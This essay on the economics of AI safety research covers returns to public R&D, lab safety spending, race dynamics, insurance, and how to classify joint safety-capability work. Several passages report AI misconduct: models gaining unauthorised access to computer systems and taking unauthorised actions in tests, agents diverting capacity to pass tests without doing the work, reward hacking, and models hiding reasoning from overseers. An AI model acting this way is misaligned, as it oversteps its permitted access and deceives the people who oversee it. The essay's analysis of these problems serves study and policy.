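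De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 69 foreign economies in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*. They roughly calculate that the worldwide return to American public research outside defence is about twice the domestic return. Most of the foreign benefit went to countries outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, probably in part because anyone can read openly published science. The social return therefore depends on which countries are counted, and a national estimate can leave out about half the benefit.

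The CBO's *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to estimate the effect of spending an extra $30 billion a year on non-defence research for ten years. The first treats research as a stock of capital that raises productivity, and draws on evidence such as Fieldhouse and Mertens's. The second estimates the contribution of the additional researchers whom the money would employ and train.

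The second method gives larger effects than the first early on but smaller effects later. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) reports that each federal dollar raises the present value of output over 30 years by $3.57 if the government borrows the money, and by $3.82 if it cuts other spending or raises taxes instead. These figures are lower than a return of 140 percent might suggest because agencies take up to seven years to spend a year's funding, the effect on productivity comes later still, and the calculation stops after 30 years.

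### Why the next dollar may earn something different

Agriculture has by far the largest collection of estimates. Alston and Pardey draw on 292 studies of agricultural research and of the advisory services that bring it to farmers. After excluding two extreme outliers, the average return was 81 percent and the median was 44 percent, because a few very large estimates pull up the average. The table shows that median beside the other estimates.

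| Study | Research covered | Private return | Social return | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches (1958) | Hybrid corn | Not estimated | 35–40% | Internal |
| Mansfield and colleagues (1977) | 17 industrial innovations | 25% | 56% | Internal |
| Bloom and colleagues | 705 American firms | 21% | 55% | Yearly gain |
| Lucking and colleagues | 1,985 American firms | 14% | 58% | Yearly gain |
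| Mansfield (1991) | Academic research used by 76 firms | Not estimated | 28% | Internal |
| Alston and Pardey | 292 agricultural studies | Not estimated | 44% (median) | Mostly internal |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | American public research outside defence | Not estimated | 140–210% | Yearly gain |

Applying a number from the table to a new field would be a mistake, partly because of the bias towards successful programmes that Martin pointed out. Suppose a programme funds ten projects at $1 million each, and two of them succeed and bring in $2 million a year each. A study of the two successes would report a return of 200 percent, while the programme as a whole earned 40 percent. Hybrid corn was an obvious success, and we can't learn from Griliches's figure how many other crops received research money without producing a return.

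Even the 40 percent is an average. If the funders chose the most promising projects first, an eleventh would probably earn less than 40 percent, and it might earn nothing. But a new field may still have its easiest discoveries ahead of it, so the next dollar spent there could earn more than the average in an older field. We can't tell from past returns in other fields which case applies to a new one.

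Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of a careful study of one programme may not hold for public research more broadly. Economy-wide studies such as Fieldhouse and Mertens's avoid this problem, but like the Jones and Summers ratio, they average over very different kinds of work.

The estimates for companies come closer to what a funder needs, because they measure the effect of slightly more research at existing firms. But the spillovers they measure depend on other firms doing related work and being able to use the results. A new field often has few such firms, and the lower social returns to research in technological niches suggest that its spillovers may be small at first. They could then grow quickly as more people enter the field. A study of mature industries wouldn't predict the small initial spillovers or their later growth.

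Alston and Pardey conclude that published returns to agricultural research are, on the whole, too high. They note that raising a dollar in taxes costs society more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some useful activity, and that most studies leave out this extra cost. They also found that many studies credit a programme with gains that depended on research someone else had paid for.

The finding that research brings large benefits to people who didn't pay for it still holds, because studies with quite different weaknesses support it. But the older averages are a poor guide to the size of the benefit in a field without a track record.

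### Medical research and the value of avoided harm

Medical research is the closest precedent for safety research, because much of its benefit comes from preventing illness and death. Cockburn and Henderson estimate that public spending on biomedical research may return as much as 30 percent a year. This figure is similar to the other estimates, but it covers only the effect of public research on research in the drug industry.

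Public research matters to drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson examined 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that two industry experts had picked as the most important for treatment. Only five were developed with essentially no public-sector contribution. One study they cite found that when the NIH spends 1 percent more on research, drug companies spend 0.6 to 0.7 percent more on their own research 6 to 10 years later.

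Unpublished work by the economist Andrew Toole comes closest to a direct estimate of the return. It implied that a 1 percent larger stock of public basic research eventually leads to 2.0 to 2.4 percent more new drugs, and that drug companies earn 11 to 32 percent on what the public spent. This return is the part of the spillover that drug companies capture as profit, so it is only part of the social return. It is also not the private return, as the detector example used that term, because taxpayers paid for the research.

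Cockburn and Henderson regard 30 percent as a conservative estimate of the social return because it leaves out most of the benefit to patients. American life expectancy rose from 63.6 years in 1940 to 75.1 in 1990, and new drugs were one important cause among many. If a drug saves a patient from a heart attack, that patient may have been willing to pay many times its price, and the difference does not appear in any company's accounts. When the patent expires and the price falls, the company's revenue from the drug also falls, although each patient who takes it benefits as much as before.

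Some of the most useful medical research doesn't lead directly to a product. The Framingham heart study, which the American government funded, showed that people with high blood pressure are more likely to develop heart disease and die. This gave drug companies a reason to look for medicines that lower blood pressure. If we credited only the makers of those medicines, we would leave out the research that identified the danger.

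Economists can try to measure health directly, for instance in quality-adjusted life years, which give a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. This requires judgements about how bad different illnesses are and how much of any improvement a particular treatment caused. Cockburn and Henderson warn that such judgements will always be open to question. But leaving health out is also a judgement, since it assigns a value of zero to most of what medical research is meant to achieve.

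Webre saw the same difficulty in research on climate change. Industry was unlikely to use the results soon, so a survey like Mansfield's would have shown almost no return, even though the research could be crucial to the economy if the warnings were right. He thought research for a public purpose, such as defence or health, should be judged by how much it contributes to that purpose.

Vaccines show the gap between private and social returns most clearly. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, and it also protects others who might have caught the disease from that person, though they pay nothing. After the smallpox vaccine eradicated the disease, countries stopped vaccinating their populations and most of the vaccine's sales disappeared, so its sales were a poor measure of the good it had done.

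## Do AI labs spend too little on safety research?

Labs spend too little on safety research if another dollar spent on it would do society more good than the same dollar spent elsewhere. Nobody has measured this. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect a shortfall in research that protects people other than a lab's own customers, and weaker reasons to expect one in research that makes a product work better. Spending figures do little to answer the question, partly because labs publish so few of them.

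### What labs and outside funders spend

The clearest recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of the compute (processing power) in the company's AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. It also covers how much of the research AI does itself and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. One reason for tracking compute, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

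The 6 percent is a conservative estimate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute isn't necessarily its share of the effort.

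Some safety research is very cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents closed 97 percent of the target performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

Shares of compute, staff and money can therefore differ widely. Suppose a lab pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each, a quarter of them work on safety, and research compute costs $5 billion, of which safety uses 6 percent. Safety then costs $250 million in salaries and $300 million in compute, or about 9 percent of the $6 billion total. A critic could truthfully report 6 percent and the lab's press office 25 percent. (The figures are invented.)

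News reports also disagree about what a second number from Anthropic's analysis, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. If EconoTimes is right, the number doesn't measure safety research.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised its new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured so far, over the following four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise,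 the team's share would have shrunk as the company added compute, because the pledge covered only what it had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the share would have dropped to 2 percent.

Stock market filings may not show much about safety spending, because American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development expense but not how much of it went to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale, still gives outsiders a better view of its finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, highlights $141 billion raised, $131 billion still on hand, and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. OpenAI may not disclose similar information until later, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its expected share sale in 2027.

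Funders outside the labs work with much smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Anthropic's cash is more than 3,000 times that amount. The British government's AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project with £15 million in July 2025, and it had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, partly with money from OpenAI. Both funders spend more on AI safety overall than these single programmes.

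Adding these numbers together would be a mistake. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of one week's research compute, while OpenAI's 20 percent was a promised share of a fixed amount of compute, and the company apparently didn't keep that promise. The $800 billion covers future purchases, for serving customers as well as for research. The grants are measured in money, but adding the Alignment Project to the labs' own spending would count OpenAI's contribution twice. Labs also have no common method for deciding what counts as safety research, so even two labs' shares of compute from the same week might not be comparable.

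### What a lab gets back

A lab has several selfish reasons to pay for safety research:

- Models that do what users ask are easier to sell.
- Customers who trust an AI agent will give it more valuable work, such as handling payments.
- Incidents take up staff time, drive customers away and attract investigators.
- A lab that took reasonable precautions is less likely to lose a lawsuit.
- Some researchers choose their employer on this basis. Leike, for one, went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

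Other benefits are spillovers, like those to rival labs and the public in the deception detector example. If the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, everyone alive benefits, but the lab can't charge them for it.

Recent incidents show how AI models can harm third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in another firm's test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth case, the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A break-in harms the owner of a computer system even if they have never bought anything from Anthropic.

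How much of the benefit a lab captures depends on the project. Research that stops a chatbot from giving bad legal advice mostly protects the company that runs the chatbot, and that company will pay for it. Research on whether a future model could escape human control mostly protects people who aren't customers.

### Tsoy's model of a lab and its clients

The lab may provide too little safety even when the client is willing to pay for it. Tsoy (2026) shows why in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using a model of one AI lab that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run their chatbots on the same AI. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and it may have to pay a penalty. Tsoy assumes the lab bears none of these losses directly.

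The lab and its clients make their decisions in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. Each client bargains with the lab over a fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the solution starts with the last step and works backwards. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

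a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the cost of accidents. The client adds *k* units of its own safety data to the *n* units the lab provided. The lab's data is less relevant to any one client's business, so it has an exponent ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units from the lab are worth 10 of the client's own. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents decline with more training, and *b* sets how expensive they are.

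Each client keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves. The client therefore has a target level of training and makes up whatever the lab hasn't provided. If the lab provides more, the clients add less, so the total stays at the target until the lab's training alone exceeds it.

Suppose a lab has ten clients, each with a target of 30 units of data. A unit costs a client $4,000 and the lab $1,000, ρ is 0.5, and the lab and each client have equal bargaining power. The lab then buys 100 units for $100,000. Those are worth 10 units to each client, so each client buys 20 more, for $800,000 across all ten. The lab and its clients spend $900,000 in total.

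If the lab bought 400 units instead, they would be worth 20 units to each client. The lab would spend $400,000, and the clients would spend $400,000 in total on the remaining 10 units each. The chatbots would be just as safe, and the lab and its clients together would spend $100,000 less. But the lab doesn't do this, because it would spend an extra $300,000 and get back only $200,000 in higher fees. Bargaining splits the benefit equally, so fees rise by half of the $400,000 the clients save.

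In general, as long as the clients add some training themselves, the lab buys

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ ÷ λ_p)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

where m is the number of clients, φ is the lab's share of the bargaining surplus, and λ and λ_p are the costs of a unit of data to a client and to the lab. The amount that minimises the total bill has the same formula without φ. With φ at one half and ρ at 0.5, the lab therefore buys a quarter of that amount.

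The problem arises partly because the lab pays for its training before it negotiates with clients, who then have no reason to reimburse it. The clients could all gain by agreeing in advance to pay the lab for more training, but each would rather let the others pay.

The formula assumes a flat subscription fee. A fee per token (a short piece of text, the usual unit for pricing AI models) increases the shortfall, because it raises the client's cost of each sale and leaves less profit to share. With ten clients whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the lab would buy about 66 units instead of 100.

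Competition between the clients works in the other direction. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. Its profit therefore rises by more than the industry's. Bloom and his coauthors measured this effect, called business stealing, for ordinary research. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, the same ten clients aim for 30 units, while a target of 15 would maximise the industry's combined profit.

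Whether the extra safety is wasted depends on the standard. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for the industry and its customers together, counting what customers gain from lower prices and larger sales. That level is about 29 units, so the clients overshoot by only 3 percent. This measure leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. If the agencies don't pay for all of that harm, 30 units could easily be too few.

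A regulator could make up the lab's shortfall in several ways. Requiring the lab to buy 400 units would lower its profits by $100,000 and raise the clients' by $200,000, for a combined gain of $100,000. But a strict enough requirement could drive the lab out of the market. A subsidy avoids this but costs public money. Higher fines for accidents give everyone more reason to invest but lower profits. A minimum standard for the clients has no effect if they already exceed it.

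Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers small, frequent errors that get steadily rarer with more data, and the client bears the losses from them. A catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry, and there may be no earlier cases to train on. The main version also has only one lab, so no competitor can copy its methods or release a product first. And the lab buys training data for one AI model, whereas research produces knowledge that other labs can use. The result is therefore a good argument about chatbots that misbehave, but it probably understates the shortfall in the research that the labs' critics have in mind.

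### Races, fixed costs and shared risk

When there are several labs, each also has to worry about falling behind. Suppose two labs are each about to release a model, and either could delay for more safety work. Each delay lowers a shared risk by an amount worth $1 billion to each lab, but a lab that delays alone loses $2 billion of business to its rival. If both delay, each keeps its customers and is $2 billion better off than if neither had delayed, because of the lower risk.

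Each lab still does better by going ahead. If its rival goes ahead too, delaying would cost it $1 billion on balance. If its rival delays, it gains $1 billion from the lower risk and $2 billion in new business, which beats the $2 billion it would get by waiting as well. So neither waits, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed to. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. (The amounts are again invented.)

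Labs behave as if something like this were true. Anthropic once pledged to stop building more capable AI if it could no longer ensure the systems were safe, but later loosened the pledge to compete with other AI companies, as Sarah Myers West explains in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option of a slowdown so that alignment research can keep up, in a report covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

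These statements fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would like everyone to slow down but nobody wants to go first. They are weak evidence, though, because a company risks little by endorsing a slowdown that may never happen. A race reduces safety research that delays a release or is useful only after several years, but it doesn't reduce every kind. Labs that compete to sell AI agents have to make them reliable enough to sell, and that takes some alignment research.

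*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds two more reasons to expect too little safety research. The research has fixed, upfront costs, and its benefits spill over to other labs. Together these can stop a project that neither would stop alone. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five equal competitors $30 million before it becomes obsolete. None of them would develop it alone, even though together they would save $150 million. A single lab serving the whole market might save the full $150 million, so it would go ahead. The five competitors could split the cost, but each would prefer to wait and copy.

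The labs also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to do the same to AI companies. A lab that prevents such an accident therefore also protects its rivals' business, but gets nothing from them in return.

Investors may not correct any of this, even though they lose money in a disaster. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, explains why in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners didn't authorise, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to check. As agents divert more capacity across the economy, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Each investor accounts for the possible loss but treats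 its probability as given, because one firm barely affects it.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms, and one firm's badly controlled agents raise the chance of a disaster by 0.001 percentage points. If the disaster would cost every firm $10 million, the added risk creates an expected loss of $100 for that firm and $100,000 for all firms together. A $5,000 check that removed this risk would be well worth it for the economy, but the firm would be spending $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100.

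Pinter finds that a small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verifying what agents do can make people better off. This is about the closest the theory comes to showing that firms should spend less on capability and more on safety. But the benefit isn't guaranteed if firms verify more without cutting capacity. Agents then do more useful work, and firms compete for staff to work alongside them, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so the agents, whose objectives give some weight to profit, have more reason to divert capacity again.

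Markets don't always build too much AI in Pinter's model. In a two-industry version, he constructs an example in which they build too little in one industry. He also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version. Their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from shared risk, at least for now. Pinter treats these values as guesses, not estimates, but they don't show a large shortfall today.

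### Can liability and insurance raise the private return?

If a lab had to pay for all the harm it caused, preventing that harm would be worth as much to the lab as to everyone else. Liability law is meant to achieve this, and it can work quite well for modest harms. It fails when the harm exceeds what the lab could pay, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness.

Even a company with as much cash as Anthropic, which has $131 billion, could have far less to lose from a catastrophe than society does. Suppose a safety project would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The project is worth $100 million to society, but only about $13 million to the company if the company could lose only its cash. Its owners would presumably lose its future profits too, which raises the project's value to the company, but the damage from a large enough disaster would always exceed what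 the company could lose. Courts also can't award damages if nobody can prove which model caused the harm.

Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also make their clients more careful by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them, making them pay part of any loss, and refusing to cover a lab that doesn't follow certain practices. Some insurers have paid for safety research themselves. Trout concludes that these efforts are most likely to outweigh the moral hazard for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

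He recommends that governments require the leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. An insurer that covers every major lab would recover much of the value of a new safety method, because it would pay fewer claims no matter which lab used it. In the example with five labs, the insurer would save $150 million, so it would be willing to pay the $50 million. This solves much of the spillover problem, but not for losses above the policy limit.

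Trout doesn't think this would happen by default. In other industries, insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but didn't fund the research. The proposal still helps show where the shortfall lies, because a mandate like this would change very little if labs already had strong enough private reasons to prevent catastrophes.

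### The case that labs already spend enough

People who doubt that labs underfund safety can cite Tsoy's model, in which even a lab that faces no liability and has no reputation to lose earns higher fees for a safer product. Many real labs face both risks. As AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, customers have more to lose from a model that misbehaves, so the private return to some kinds of alignment research is probably rising.

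It's harder to tell how much customers will pay for safety when it competes with performance. Anthropic has built much of its public image on safety, and it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth that quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical quality. If he's right, Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't stop customers from responding when a rival's product became more useful.

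Some labs also accept costs that a simple model of profit would rule out. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

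Anthropic may have expected the delay to be profitable, because a security failure would cost more than six weeks of lost time. If so, the private return to caution is higher than the racing argument suggests. Or it may have expected to lose money and delayed anyway. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose, and a trust with no financial stake generally has the authority to elect most of its board. That structure permits spending on safety beyond what is profitable, but it doesn't specify an amount. Mowshowitz also thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

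Either reading counts against the simplest version of the underfunding claim, that no lab ever pays for safety it can't sell. But we can't infer much from either about labs with other owners, and a single six-week delay is limited evidence.

### Why a low share doesn't prove underfunding

Whether 6 percent is too little depends on what the next dollar spent on safety research would achieve and what it would have done otherwise. There is no reason why the right share should be 20 or 50 percent. Six percent could be too much if the best safety projects cost $18,000 each and a lab has already funded all the good ones. But if each project leads to three better ones, 20 percent could be too little.

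A high social return to safety research doesn't by itself show that a lab should move money there from capability research, because the social return to capability research may be just as high. A lab that cares only about profit divides its money between the two until the last dollar spent on each earns it the same return, say 15 percent a year. Suppose the social return to safety research at that point is 45 percent. Ordinary research by companies has a similar gap between private and social returns, so the social return to capability research might be 45 percent too. In that case the lab is doing too little research of both kinds, and moving money from one to the other would achieve nothing.

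The comparison changes if capability research does harm that the lab doesn't bear, for example by making rivals hurry or adding to a shared risk. If subtracting that harm lowers the social return on capability research to 10 percent, each dollar moved from capability research to safety research adds 35 cents a year to social benefit. Arguments about races and shared risk are therefore stronger evidence that labs have the wrong balance than arguments about spillovers, which mostly show that labs, like other companies, do too little research overall.

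The alternatives to spending on safety research also depend on who is spending. A lab can move a dollar from capability research to safety research. A government or a foundation would take it from vaccines, schools or taxpayers, and has to ask whether the lab would have paid for the work anyway. Safety research could therefore be a better use of the dollar than the alternatives for a lab but not for a government or a foundation, or the reverse.

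A funder could learn something about what additional safety funding would achieve by watching what safety teams do when their budgets change. Leike's complaint about compute suggests that his team had experiments ready that it could have run with more compute. If the team had instead been short of qualified people, extra money might mostly have raised salaries. But capability teams are short of compute too, so a fair test would have to compare the experiments that safety and capability teams gave up.

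## How should research that improves both safety and capability be counted?

An estimate of the social return should compare all of a project's effects, including any harm from speeding up AI development, with its full cost. Labeling the project safety or capability research does not change this estimate. The label does matter when measuring how much a lab spends on safety, because the choice of rule for classifying projects can change the result severalfold.

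Economists call two outputs of a single process joint products. For example, a sheep yields both wool and meat, and there is no correct way to divide the cost of its feed between them. A lot of AI research has the same problem because it produces both safety and capability, and one of these products may also do harm.

Suppose a lab releases one new model a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. A better training method cuts that chance to 0.8 percent. It also speeds up development, so the lab now releases three models every two years. Each model is safer, but the yearly risk has risen from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. The lab's private return may be high, because it has more and better models to sell. Most of the extra risk falls on other people, so it is a negative spillover. If that spillover is large enough, the social return is negative.

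Faster progress isn't always bad for society. People get the benefits of better models sooner. The lab would probably have built the same models eventually, so the harm is that people have less time to prepare for them. The value of that time is hard to estimate.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It addresses the alignment problem that nobody can write a formula for good behaviour in most tasks, though people can often recognise it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. Training took about 900 comparisons.

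OpenAI later used the method on its language model GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Further training pushed the first model towards answers that the second one scored highly.

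The new models made things up less often, and people liked their answers much better. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a cheap alignment method, had made a language model much easier to sell. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million users two months later, according to the bank UBS. Critics of RLHF research argue that it brought money and competitors into AI sooner and so left less time for harder alignment problems. They also worry that RLHF teaches models to please the people rating them, which could hide faults instead of removing them.

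Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until a basic method works. He thought labs would soon have found other ways to make models useful, so the research didn't speed up AI progress much. He also argued that if models had stayed clumsy for longer, people would have underestimated them, and progress might have come more abruptly later.

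Nobody knows how long substitutes for RLHF would have taken to develop. If a similar product would have appeared a year later without RLHF research, that research deserves credit for one year of better-behaved chatbots and blame for one year of faster investment. A short delay therefore reduces both the credit and the blame, and the net social effect could be small in either direction, though there is much less doubt about the private return.

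Labs have since combined safety and capability training even more closely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. A lab that wanted to report the cost of training for harmlessness would have to devise a way to divide the cost of the whole stage.

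### Interpretability

Interpretability research also has commercial uses, though its commercial success has been less obvious than that of RLHF. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's safety and interpretability research has both public benefit and for-profit value, and that the company keeps it in-house for this reason.

Goodfire, a start-up, sells an interpretability product called Silico to people working on language models, life sciences and robotics. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models when they are reward hacking, or earning a reward in training without doing the task properly. The company built probes, small detectors that read a model's internal state, to catch this in real time. A lab could use the probes to stop a dangerous agent, or to reduce reward hacking in training, which would probably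 produce an agent that does more of the work customers pay for.

Interpretability has contributed to the design of a new kind of model in at least one case. Researchers at Anthropic had identified "induction heads", parts of a model that detect when a sequence is repeating and predict that it will continue as it did before. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a test based on this finding to identify what a rival to the standard transformer design lacked. Their improved version came close to matching transformers at predicting text. This is a capability spillover, but it doesn't show that interpretability has sped up the leading labs by much.

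The mix may be changing as interpretability teams turn to more practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving problems directly. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehaved. The private return has probably risen, because a lab can capture more of the benefit from this work than from a general theory of neural networks, which is closer to the basic research that Arrow expected firms to neglect.

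### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to separate progress in safety from progress in capability. They use "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
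2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and it gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 percent and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

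For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. Ren and his coauthors treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse on safety.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
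| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Avoiding discrimination | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Three types of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

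About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, including the tests of human preference, which is what RLHF trains for. A lab can therefore raise its "alignment" score just by building a bigger model.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in chat models because it also rewards accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20 percent.

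When the correlation is high, an estimate of returns may give research too much credit. If the next, larger model would have been more truthful anyway, a research programme shouldn't be credited with the whole improvement. The negative correlations may point to better opportunities, since those problems get worse unless somebody works on them. In a more recent example from Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder for people to spot bad intentions by reading what the model writes.

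But a correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of a single research project. A new technique could make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. To measure a technique's effect, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it, on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues note that norms for this kind of testing have historically been weak. They also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so we can't classify it from their results.

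### Rules for classifying compute

Several proposals from 2026 classify a lab's compute instead of its test scores. They come from people who want to slow AI development and need to check that labs comply. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all such plans depend on audited records of how labs use their compute.

The simplest rule is to count a project as safety research if it is intended to make AI safer. But intent is easy to misreport, and people can be sincerely wrong about it. Ren and his coauthors point out that work from a well-known safety team is often labeled safety research by default, that companies like to look responsible, and that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe their work as safety.

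Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stricter rule, under which compute counts as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even when the same work improves safety. Each lab would log its computing jobs, classify them using both AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it classed as non-capability work. Dean and Larsen admit that capability compute is hard to define crisply. They mainly want to prevent labs from making large capability gains with compute they have put in another category.

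Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think it is better to count too much as capability work than too little. They say that calling everything a lab does "capabilities" would be simple and robust, but they reject this partly because it would leave labs no compute for improving safety. They therefore exempt what they call "narrow safety activities".

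To see how much the rule matters, suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research. It spends $750 million on bigger models and better data, with no safety purpose, and $250 million on three projects meant to make its models safer. The table gives invented figures for the three projects, in millions of dollars. Gains and harms are annual.

| Project | Cost | Harm avoided | Other gains | Harm from faster progress | Social return |
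|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | 150 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 20% |
| Interpretability tools for training | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
| Monitoring for sabotage | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

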